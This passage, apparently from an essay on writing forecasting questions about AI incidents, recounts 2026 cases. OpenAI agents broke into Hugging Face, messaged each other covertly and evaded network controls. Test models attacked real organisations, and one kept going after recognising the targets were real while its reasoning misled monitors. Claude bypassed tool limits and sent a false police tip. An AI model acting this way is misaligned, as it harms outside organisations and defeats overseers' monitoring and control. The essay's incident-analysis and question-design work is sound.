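| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to unexpected behaviour by its agents |
| 20 July | The two companies compare findings |
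| 21 July | OpenAI publicly names its own models |

The comparison on 20 July began when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an outside account. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation. This evidence is unusually good because the two companies collected it separately and for different reasons.

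The public learned where the intrusion at Hugging Face came from five days after the first announcement, whereas Krebs took 118 days to name Mirai's authors. The speed was partly luck, because the alert on 19 July concerned other things the agents were doing inside OpenAI's systems, unrelated to the intrusion. Two days earlier, OpenAI was still asking about the break-in as a worried customer.

Hugging Face was right that AI agents had carried out the attack, but its records couldn't show whether a person had told them to target the company. A criminal's agents could have left much the same traces, so only the records of whoever ran the agents could show that. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that the models had been taking a hacking test with some safeguards deliberately switched off, and had gone to Hugging Face to look for the answers. People had told the models to hack within an exercise,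 but the models had picked the real victim themselves. Anyone writing a forecasting question about an "autonomous attack" would need to specify whether such a case counts.

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to assess the models' behaviour. In the meantime OpenAI kept disclosing more, adding on 28 July that the models had used accounts on four other services during the incident. By the next day Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, and Fortune (2026) was calling the case "the first significant autonomous AI hack". The later technical report revealed that agents in unrelated OpenAI training runs had already used strangers' Hugging Face credentials in May.

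OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June responders identified the test involved, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity took down an internal server, responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. Testing resumed two days later, because the leaders in charge of incident response hadn't yet understood that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. So OpenAI had the logs in June, and staff were reading them, but it didn't anticipate what followed. It concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

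### Older incidents that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic began notifying all three organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The two it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

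The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find secret information on a fictional organisation's computers. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests.

The search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again but no others as serious. Anthropic published the result on 9 September. A question about how many such incidents Anthropic had found would have resolved to three in July and four in September.

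Irregular ran tests for other developers too. On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, during one of Irregular's exercises. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the exercise's fictional company shared its name with a real one, and that Gemini stopped once it detected that it had reached real companies. Irregular said it had notified the relevant developers in late July.

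Google had therefore known about the incidents for about seven weeks. The *Wall Street Journal* found that Google disclosed them only after reporters asked, according to Wu's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *谷歌承认其AI模型在安全测试中侵入三家公司系统*. Google said it had no need to publish the incidents because the model had stopped and done no damage. It also said it had contacted the companies. That may be enough for the victims, but it doesn't inform people who are trying to count such incidents.

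Meta and OpenAI also had incidents in Irregular's tests. (The intrusion at Hugging Face was separate and began in OpenAI's own test environment.) Irregular says the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that they are therefore more about managing a supplier than about what AI can do. That is a fair account of how the models got onto the internet, but not of why one of them carried on after recognising that its target was real. Constantin also places the incidents in May, but Anthropic's cases date from January and April. The paper still makes a good point about counting, since someone resolving a question on how many AI systems had escaped a test in 2026 could treat these cases as one event, four events or more.

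### What the transcripts couldn't settle

In July, Anthropic attributed its three incidents mainly to operational failure. It said Claude had attacked real systems believing they were part of the simulation. The evidence was Claude's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, in which Claude repeatedly called the environment simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

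Anthropic had changed its view because of experiments. Researchers restarted one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the middle of its incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model single pieces of output from the incident, without the context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified carrying on.

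An unreleased research model had looked better in July, because it stopped by itself when it identified its target as real. But it kept attacking in most of the researchers' reruns of the incident, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

The transcripts had shown within a day what Claude did and what people had told it to do, and those findings stand. An explanation of why Claude did it took about six weeks longer, required access to the models themselves, and is still partly uncertain. Outsiders couldn't have worked out that explanation from a published transcript, especially for a model that Anthropic never released. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks.

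The model's written reasoning can also mislead automated searches. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for reckless behaviour in a model's chain of thought. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that nothing was real led them to the same conclusion.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers less serious behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, accessed restricted or paid data, and bypassed limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, and described the impact as minimal.

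One of them identified itself. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it landed on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form, indicating it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police.

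Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, also reports their complaint that nobody had informed them for months. Anthropic told them 81 days after the tip, which is closer to three months than two. More frequent searches would speed up detection but not reporting, which requires an earlier call to the police. Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

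Claude had been told to perform tasks on live pages chosen at random, but not to contact the police. In Gruber and Hilgert's scheme, its tip probably counts as an action the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction. This classification relies on Anthropic's description of the task.

### How long each answer took

| Incident | Act | Detection | Link to a developer's model | Publication | Act to publication | Source of the finding on autonomy |
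|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Claude | by mid-September 2025 | mid-September 2025 | mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | at least 2 months | Anthropic |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | by 16 July | 20 July | 16 July (intrusion), 21 July (models) | 10 days, to the naming of the models | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Claude in tests, first three incidents | from April 2026 | 23–24 July | 23–24 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Anthropic |
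| Claude in tests, fourth incident | January 2026 | August | August | 9 September | 7 to 8 months | Anthropic |
| Gemini in tests | May 2026 | by late July | by late July | 18 September | about 4 months | Google and Irregular |
| False tip in Philadelphia | 18 July 2026 | by 7 October | by 7 October | 9 October | 83 days | Anthropic |

The attribution lag, counted from public discovery, is five days for Hugging Face and zero for all the others, because in those cases the public learned about the incident and the model at the same time. The table counts from the act instead, because zero is misleading here, as it was for the Dutch government's announcement about the four Russian agents.

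Once a developer started looking, it could find the answer quickly. The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents had gone unnoticed for at least 84 days when the review began, but Anthropic had found all three by the next day. OpenAI needed about a day to get from its alert to Hugging Face. The time before anyone looked varied, and so did the time the developer then waited to publish. In July, Anthropic waited about a week to publish, while Google waited about seven weeks in its case.

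The searches also depended on one another. Hugging Face's announcement alerted OpenAI to the break-in, and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it notified the developers in late July. Google may well have learned about its May incidents because OpenAI published in July. If OpenAI had not published, the table might still lack several rows, and nobody outside the companies can say how many it lacks now. A forecasting question on whether a model under test would break into a real organisation could only have resolved No if it closed on 30 June 2026, because Claude's January break-in had not yet been disclosed.

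### When no developer can answer

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer has no log of what they did. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, the commercial models it first tried would not analyse the attack, because their safeguards didn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. None of the data left its systems, so GLM-5.2's developer has no record of the work. If the intruder had run an open-weight model this way, investigators would have had no developer's log to compare with Hugging Face's. They would have had to trace rented servers and wait for somebody to make a mistake, much as Krebs did with Mirai.

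MJ Rathbun's operator used several providers so that no single company would have the full record of the agent's work. A company that sees only a harmless-looking part of an agent's work has no reason to start a search.

An AI company may also delete its logs before anyone needs them. The January incident was at least six months old when Anthropic found it, so a company that deleted its transcripts after 90 days would have missed it. Anthropic generally keeps the records of its benchmark tests, but privacy is a good reason to delete ordinary customers' conversations, and some business customers have agreements under which the AI company keeps nothing.

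An agent might delete the evidence of what it did, so records are safer on a system it can't reach. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions. OpenAI's agents had administrator-level control of the server where they left messages for one another, and OpenAI could examine that server partly because it had preserved the storage on 5 July.

### Identifiers and incident records

The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records from the start, but didn't know that an AI had sent it. Agent identifiers are meant to tell people when they are dealing with an AI agent. Alan Chan and colleagues discussed them in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), also by Chan and colleagues, proposed a separate identifier for each running instance of a system, linked to information about it. A website could then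 send the identifier to the developer, who could go straight to the right transcript.

Such an identifier might have shortened the 81 days in Philadelphia to the time it took somebody to read the spam folder. It would have helped Hugging Face much less, because OpenAI's agents got in partly with other people's credentials, and an agent that passes itself off as somebody else is unlikely to show its own identifier. A developer could have its network attach the identifier automatically, but OpenAI's agents got round network controls that OpenAI had designed partly to keep track of what its models did online. Anyone running an open-weight model could remove the identifier.

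*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, lists what investigators need after an incident: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. It recommends that developers and deployers keep this material and make it available to investigators. The incidents of 2026 support the list. The intruder at Hugging Face was identified from two companies' logs, and Anthropic could correct its account of Mythos 5 only because it had access to the model as well as the transcript.

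For now, developers largely decide what to publish. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process with clear criteria for what it reports and when, and OpenAI plans to centralise its handling of incidents, but neither plan gives outsiders the power to demand records.

In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would make some incident reports compulsory. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026 and cited the Hugging Face intrusion as an example, but according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the draft dates from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The bill would require reports only for a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, a model that hides its actions from monitoring, or a loss of control. It exempts anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing",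 and the Hugging Face intrusion began during such testing. As drafted, the bill would probably not have required a report on any of the six entries in the table.

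## Writing questions that survive a late answer

Before the incidents of 2026, forecasting platforms had questions about AI systems that break into computers, spread like worms or cheat people out of money. The answers all depend on facts that few people can check, and each question's wording determines which facts matter and when they have to be public.

### What three AI questions require

Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* is a copy of a Metaculus question about break-ins before 2033. Manifold is a prediction market whose users mostly bet play money, and before the 2026 incidents they put the chance at 88%. Going by the title, the question resolves yes only if an AI system gets into another computer without permission, does so "independently", and somebody reports it. The computer's owner can usually establish that there was a break-in.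 Whether the system acted independently depends on what people had told it to do, and often only the operator or the AI developer has a record of those instructions.

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to meet these conditions more than six years early. On 16 July Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end", and five days later OpenAI identified the models as its own. Whether they acted "independently" is open to dispute. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but only within a test. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn told Scientific American that the system was "definitely rogue", because attacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. But in Manifold's background text, "independently" means "without human guidance", and a strict reader could object that people had guided the models towards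 hacking.

Such a reader would want a case in which nobody had asked for hacking. That may describe one of the less serious incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October, a month after its last report on the break-ins during hacking tests. In that incident, Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw. So the answer is probably Yes on either reading, but a question with the same title and a deadline of 1 September 2026, before that disclosure, could have resolved Yes or No.

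Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* page on self-replication reproduces the criteria of another Metaculus question, which has a deadline at the start of 2030. An AI system must copy itself onto at least 50 devices. At least ten of these must belong to someone other than the main owner, and at least one copy must have run and copied itself again. The criteria exclude continued human control, but a person may release the system on purpose and receive data from it, as long as it doesn't need a deliberate signal from a person to keep spreading.

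Security firms could establish most of this from outside, by counting infected devices and taking a copy apart. Nobody has to find out who released the system or why, because accidental and deliberate releases both count. If Conficker had been an AI system, it would probably have met these criteria within days, although no court has convicted its author in 18 years.

The third question, about scams, is much harder to resolve. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* page for it requires that an AI system deliberately trick somebody out of at least $500, and that somebody confirm it had no explicit instructions to scam or break the law. The scam "must be the AI's idea". The victim can prove the loss, but only someone with the complete transcripts can show that no such instruction existed. An operator's denial isn't enough, as the MJ Rathbun case showed. The fine print suggests using the model's written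 reasoning as evidence of intent, but Anthropic based strong claims about Claude's beliefs on such reasoning and had to retract them.

The worm and scam questions belong to the same series but treat late evidence differently. Credible sources must report the scam before 2030. The worm must spread before 2030, but the criteria set no deadline for reporting it. If an AI worm spread in November 2029 and security firms recognised it in March 2030, the question could still resolve Yes, unless Metaculus had already resolved it No. A scam carried out in November 2029 but first reported in March 2030 would not count.

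### Forecasting a statement instead of a fact

One remedy is to ask only whether a particular body will make a statement. For example, Good Judgment Open's 2022 question on lethal Russian cyberattacks required a NATO member to accuse the Russian government of a cyberattack against it that killed at least five people. The accusation didn't have to be correct, so a press release would have been enough to resolve the question.

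But the forecast then depends on a government's willingness to say who was responsible. According to *Lloyd's of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Mallesons, Australia's government had publicly blamed another state for malicious cyber activity only eight times by 2022.

Metaculus is wary of such questions. Its *Question Approval Checklist* tells question writers to decide whether they want to forecast a source or the "true answer", and assumes the true answer unless they specify otherwise. It also advises against questions that depend on a person or body using particular words. One of its examples of a poor question is whether any US federal body would conclude by June 2022 that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Hubei. Officials under pressure to make such a statement often choose vague words, and forecasters then argue about whether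 those words count.

An open Metaculus question, *Will it be confirmed before 2027*, has a similar weakness. It is about whether the agents in the Hugging Face incident took any of OpenAI's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Its 14 forecasters put the chance of confirmation at 7%. That figure combines the chance of a theft with the chance that somebody confirms it in time, and OpenAI, which is best placed to know, would have reasons to keep quiet. The question could therefore resolve No even if the agents did take weights.

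### A later deadline for evidence

Good Judgment Open's question required both the deaths and the victim's accusation to come within the same 184 days. Under the assumptions used earlier for the RAND question (a median lag of 120 days, and every attack attributed eventually), only 38% of attacks would have led to an accusation in time.

A separate, later deadline for evidence would help a great deal. If s is the share of attacks attributed in time without a grace period and m is the mean lag, a grace period of G days raises that share to

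1 − (1 − s)e^(−G/m).

If the median lag is 120 days, each 120 days added to the grace period halves the share of attacks the question misses. The table also shows the effect for a median of 32 months, the rough estimate for official American or British answers in nine famous incidents.

| Grace period | Attributed in time, median lag 120 days | Attributed in time, median lag 32 months |
|---|---|---|
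| None | 38% | 6% |
| 6 months | 79% | 18% |
| 1 year | 93% | 28% |
| 2 years | 99% | 44% |

A year is therefore plenty of time for an ordinary incident but not for a notorious mystery. It would have covered every break-in by an AI model that developers disclosed in 2026, since the slowest disclosure came seven to eight months after the break-in. Incidents not yet disclosed may take longer.

Some questions still set the same deadline for an event and its documentation. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* requires an incident in 2026 that causes over $100 million in damage and is publicly documented by 31 December 2026. A trader asked about incidents that happened before the market opened but were discovered later, and was told that any incident in 2026 counted. That leaves nearly a year to document an incident from January, but only a day for one on 30 December.

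A grace period delays a No, so forecasters get their scores late, and the platform may end before then, as RAND's programme did. But forecasting can close much earlier than the question resolves. Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023), about harm done with early AI agents, took forecasts for four weeks in May and June 2023 and was scheduled to resolve in January 2027.

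A platform could also enter a provisional No at the event deadline and correct it once, after the grace period. Metaculus already lets questions specify this, for example when early election results might change. Forecasters get quick feedback, but before the correction the platform may have paid out prizes, and researchers may have copied the first answer into a dataset.

Grace periods matter most for questions about when something first happened. Metaculus has a question on when an AI will gain unauthorised access to systems outside its designated environment, and the median forecast was once June 2029. If such a question counts the date of the act, late disclosures keep moving the answer earlier. On 21 July 2026, the earliest break-in that a developer had linked to a model under test was from 11 July. By 30 July the earliest was from April, and by 9 September it was from January.

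### Splitting the question

Manifold's question *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* runs until the end of 2045, so a delay of a year or two hardly matters. But a Yes requires four things: an official report or news coverage of one, an AI system that acted on its own initiative, no explicit human instruction to break in, and an official description of the breach as serious. If each condition independently had a 70% chance of being met, the chance of a Yes would be only 24%. Forecasters couldn't tell from a No in 2046 which condition had failed.

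An author could ask separately whether an outage happened, whether an AI agent caused it, and what the agent's operator had told it to do. Victims can usually confirm the outage, and may learn from their logs that an AI agent caused it, months before anyone learns what the operator's instructions were. The first two questions could then resolve before the third.

Metaculus also has a format, the conditional pair, that would let forecasters estimate the attribution lag directly. Forecasters give the chance of a second event if a first one happens, and again if it doesn't. The first could be an attack on a water system, and the second its attribution within a year. If forecasters gave the attack a 10% chance and its attribution a 40% chance if it happened, a single question about whether both would happen would show only the combined 4%.

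Splitting a question means each part gets less attention from forecasters. Forecasts conditional on rare events also go mostly unscored. If the attack has a 10% chance of happening, there is a 90% chance that Metaculus will annul the forecast that assumes it, so forecasters have little reason to work on that forecast. And the instructions behind the attack may stay hidden however many questions there are.

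### When nobody can be sure

A question can accept an attribution that is less than certain. ESET had "medium confidence" that Sandworm attacked the Polish energy sites, and Shambaugh put the chance that MJ Rathbun had acted without its operator's approval at 75%. Accepting such statements shortens the wait but produces some wrong answers. If the accepted statements are well calibrated and average 85% confidence, about 15% of the Yes answers will be wrong. The criteria should give a number for phrases like "medium confidence", because two firms may mean different things by them.

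Another option is to appoint a panel. Metaculus has "resolution councils" for questions that could be among the most important 1% on the site, and *Long list of AI questions* includes a question that resolves to such a council's best estimate. Most questions can't have a council, because Metaculus's guidance is to reject any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the effort.

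A serious investigation takes far longer than that. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026) quotes the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, who worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. A panel with only press reports can weigh them but can't supply the missing facts.

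The panel could also answer with a probability. If it enters r instead of a 1 or a 0, a forecast of p gets a Brier score of (p − r)², and forecasters do best by giving their average expectation for r. If a panel had adopted Shambaugh's 75%, a forecast of 95% would have scored 0.04. The same forecast would score 0.0025 after a Yes and 0.90 after a No.

This could also correct the low base rates that late attributions cause. Suppose again that a platform repeats the RAND question a hundred times, with a 10% chance of an attack and 40% of attacks attributed in time. Four questions resolve Yes. For each of the other 96, a well-informed panel would put the chance of an unattributed attack at 6.25%, which together count as six more Yes answers. The average answer is then 10%, the true rate.

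But to arrive at 6.25%, the panel has to know how long attribution takes and how common attacks are, and the author wrote the question partly because nobody knows how common they are. The panel may also be tempted to copy the crowd's forecast, which would reward forecasters for agreeing with one another. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* was to resolve to its author's own probability if no clear result appeared, and the author promised not to bet on it. Metaculus doesn't let yes-or-no questions resolve to a probability.

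Annulment is the last resort, and it needs a narrow trigger. If a platform scores a question only when the answer is Yes and annuls it otherwise, forecasters should enter 99% whatever they believe, a problem Metaculus warns question writers about. It is better to annul only when an attack has clearly happened but still has no known culprit at the end of the grace period. With the same 10% and 40%, the platform would annul 6% of questions, and the best forecast would be 4/94, or about 4.3%. A No would then mean that no attack had happened, as long as people notice every attack. The base rate would still be less than half the true one, because the annulled attacks don't count.

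### How insurers deal with silent governments

Insurers have the same problem. In August 2022 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, announced that standalone cyber policies starting or renewing from 31 March 2023 must exclude losses from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or its ability to function. Each policy must also set out a "robust basis" for deciding whether a state was behind an attack, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023).

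The insurance industry's model clauses differ on what happens when no government has said who was behind an attack. Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, from November 2021, gives the most weight to attribution by the government of the country where the affected computer is located. Until that government decides, the insurer may draw its own reasonable conclusion about who was responsible, and it pays nothing during that time. If the government takes unreasonably long, never names a state or says that it can't, the insurer has to prove the attribution with other evidence.

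Lloyd's Market Association replaced its original clauses in January 2023, according to its *Cyber War & Cyber Operation Clauses Updated* (2023). One of the new clauses, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3*, no longer gives priority to government attribution or suspends payment. The insurer and customer consider whatever reasonable evidence they have, which may include an official attribution, and the insurer still bears the burden of proof. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023), a reinsurer's version, still gives priority to government attribution, with fallbacks if the government makes none.

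Forecasting questions could borrow the fallbacks and the burden of proof from the 2021 clause. A government's silence doesn't leave a claim open forever, because an insurer that can't prove its case has to pay. The clause is vague about what counts as an unreasonable length of time, but a forecasting question can give a date.

Insurers have also tried replacing a vague condition with observable events. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024) sorts the clauses in use at Lloyd's into seven types. To avoid arguments over "significant impairment", one type depends instead on whether the state responded with force and whether the attack had a broad effect on infrastructure.

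Clifford Chance points out that a government might withhold an attribution to protect businesses that would otherwise lose their insurance payout. A forecasting question is unlikely to influence that decision, but if the government did withhold the attribution, its silence would still delay the question's answer.

*State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), by another law firm, Simmons & Simmons, describes the new wordings as largely untested. It suggests that insurers may pay for the immediate response to an attack while reserving the right to refuse the rest of the claim, much like a provisional resolution. It also discusses Merck, an American drug company that claimed $1.4 billion under an older property policy for damage from NotPetya. Britain and the United States had blamed Russia for the attack, but a New Jersey court still ruled that the insurers couldn't use the war exclusion,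 because the attack wasn't "hostile" or "warlike" in the policy's sense. Official attribution was not enough to win a dispute about the meaning of "warlike", and it might not settle one about "independently" either.

### Incident reports in California and New York

Two American states have passed laws that make AI developers report serious incidents, and these reports might be a good source for forecasting questions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority.

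Few incidents qualify. Most categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face intrusion.

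The public can't read the reports either, because the law exempts them from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services has to produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first. The summary might resolve a question about whether developers had reported any critical incidents, but not one about a particular company's model.

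New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Reports from December 2025, before lawmakers amended the act, differ on when the 72 hours start. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote a passage that starts the clock when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) says a reasonable belief that one has occurred is enough. If a company investigates for two months before making that determination, the first rule gives it two months longer than the second.

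Neither deadline makes developers search their records sooner. Anthropic discovered Claude's January break-in in August, so even if the incident had qualified, the deadline would have started running about seven months after the break-in. The reports also may not show whether the model acted autonomously. California requires the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, but not what people had told the model to do. The insurance publisher IRMI lists the same items for New York.

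California's law defines catastrophic risk to include cyberattacks by a model with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A resolver could apply this wording without deciding whose idea the attack was, though people may disagree about what counts as "meaningful".

Public incident databases are easier to consult, but their entries may not have an institution's authority. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), from the same partly AI-written monitor that covered PromptLock, carries a warning not to report the information as the OECD's official view. A question that depended on what "the OECD" had found would be hard to resolve from such an entry.

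### Testing the rules on Mirai, Stuxnet and Conficker

Suppose that somebody had written questions about each of these three with a deadline two years after discovery. (For Mirai, the clock again starts with the outage of Krebs's site.) They would have resolved as follows:

| What the question requires | Mirai (by 22 September 2018) | Stuxnet (by 17 June 2012) | Conficker (by 21 November 2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
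| Researchers or the press establish the purpose | Yes, January 2017 | Yes, November 2010 | No |
| The press names the author or sponsor | Yes, January 2017 | Yes, 1 June 2012 | No |
| A government confirms who it was | Yes, December 2017 | No | No |
| The author pleads guilty or a court convicts him | Yes, December 2017 | No | No |

Mirai passes every test only because the questions are about its author. Two years after the attack on Dyn, nobody had publicly identified the attacker. A question that required Mirai's authors to be sentenced within two years would have resolved yes with only four days to spare. If the two years had started when Mirai first became public, on 31 August 2016, the sentences would have come 18 days late.

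The Stuxnet question resolves Yes on press reports, with 16 days to spare. If the *New York Times* had held its story for three weeks, the question would have resolved No unless it had a one-month grace period. No grace period has been long enough for official confirmation, because the two governments that could give it are the suspects. Question writers should avoid relying on a single source that would have to admit its own responsibility.

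An extra year wouldn't have changed any answer in the table. It would have helped only with a question about who had used Conficker, because Ukraine's security service named a fraud ring in June 2011. The remedies that accept uncertainty work better for a question about who wrote Conficker. By 2009, members of the Conficker Working Group thought it probably came from Ukraine, so a panel in November 2010 could have given a high probability to Ukrainian criminals, and the account published in 2019 would have supported that judgment. A question about whether anyone would use the botnet to make money could have resolved Yes within five months.

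### A model question

The question below is about disruption because AI models broke into outside organisations several times in 2026, and we would learn little from another break-in. The question allows an extra year for evidence to emerge.

**Will an AI agent disrupt an organisation's services in 2027 without anyone having told it to attack that organisation?**

1. **Event.** Between 1 January and 31 December 2027 (UTC), an AI agent gets into a computer system without the owner's permission and thereby stops a service that the owner provides to outsiders for at least two hours. A statement by the owner or by a security firm that investigated is enough to establish this.
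2. **Human role.** Nobody told the agent to attack that organisation or approved the attack beforehand. General orders, such as to get the highest score, don't prevent a Yes. Nor do orders to attack a different or simulated target, unless the agent simply followed a name or address in its instructions that turned out to belong to a real organisation.
3. **What doesn't matter.** The agent's owner can be unknown. Accidents, safety tests and crimes all count.
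4. **Sources on the human role.** By 31 December 2028, at least one of these must publish a finding that point 2 holds:
   - an outside investigator who has seen the agent's instructions and logs
   - a court or a government agency
   - the agent's developer or operator, under its own name, if it has the agent's instructions and logs and the victim confirms that its agent was responsible.
5. **Confidence.** The source must consider point 2 at least 75% likely. "High confidence" is enough, but "medium confidence" isn't, unless the source gives a figure.
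6. **Disagreement.** If accepted sources contradict one another, three people named when the question opens decide by 31 March 2029. None of them may forecast on the question or work for a company involved.
7. **Resolution.** The question resolves Yes as soon as an incident meets points 1 to 5, unless point 6 applies. If none has by the end of 2028, the platform annuls the question if an incident met point 1 but no accepted source has settled point 2. Otherwise it resolves No.
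8. **Closing date and later evidence.** Forecasting closes on 31 December 2027. Evidence published after 2028 doesn't change the answer, but the platform adds a dated note for anyone who uses the question to calculate a base rate.

If the Hugging Face intrusion had happened in July 2027 and caused a long enough outage, this question could have resolved Yes within about ten days, once OpenAI had named its models and the two companies' evidence matched. The 2025 espionage campaign wouldn't have counted, because people directed the attacks. Google's Gemini incidents probably wouldn't have counted either, since the fictional target shared its name with a real company.

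The annulment rule slightly changes what forecasters should enter. If they see a 10% chance of Yes, a 5% chance of annulment and an 85% chance of No, their best forecast is 10/95, or about 10.5%. Annulment would be most likely after an attack by an open-weight model running on a private machine, or by an agent like MJ Rathbun, with an anonymous operator.
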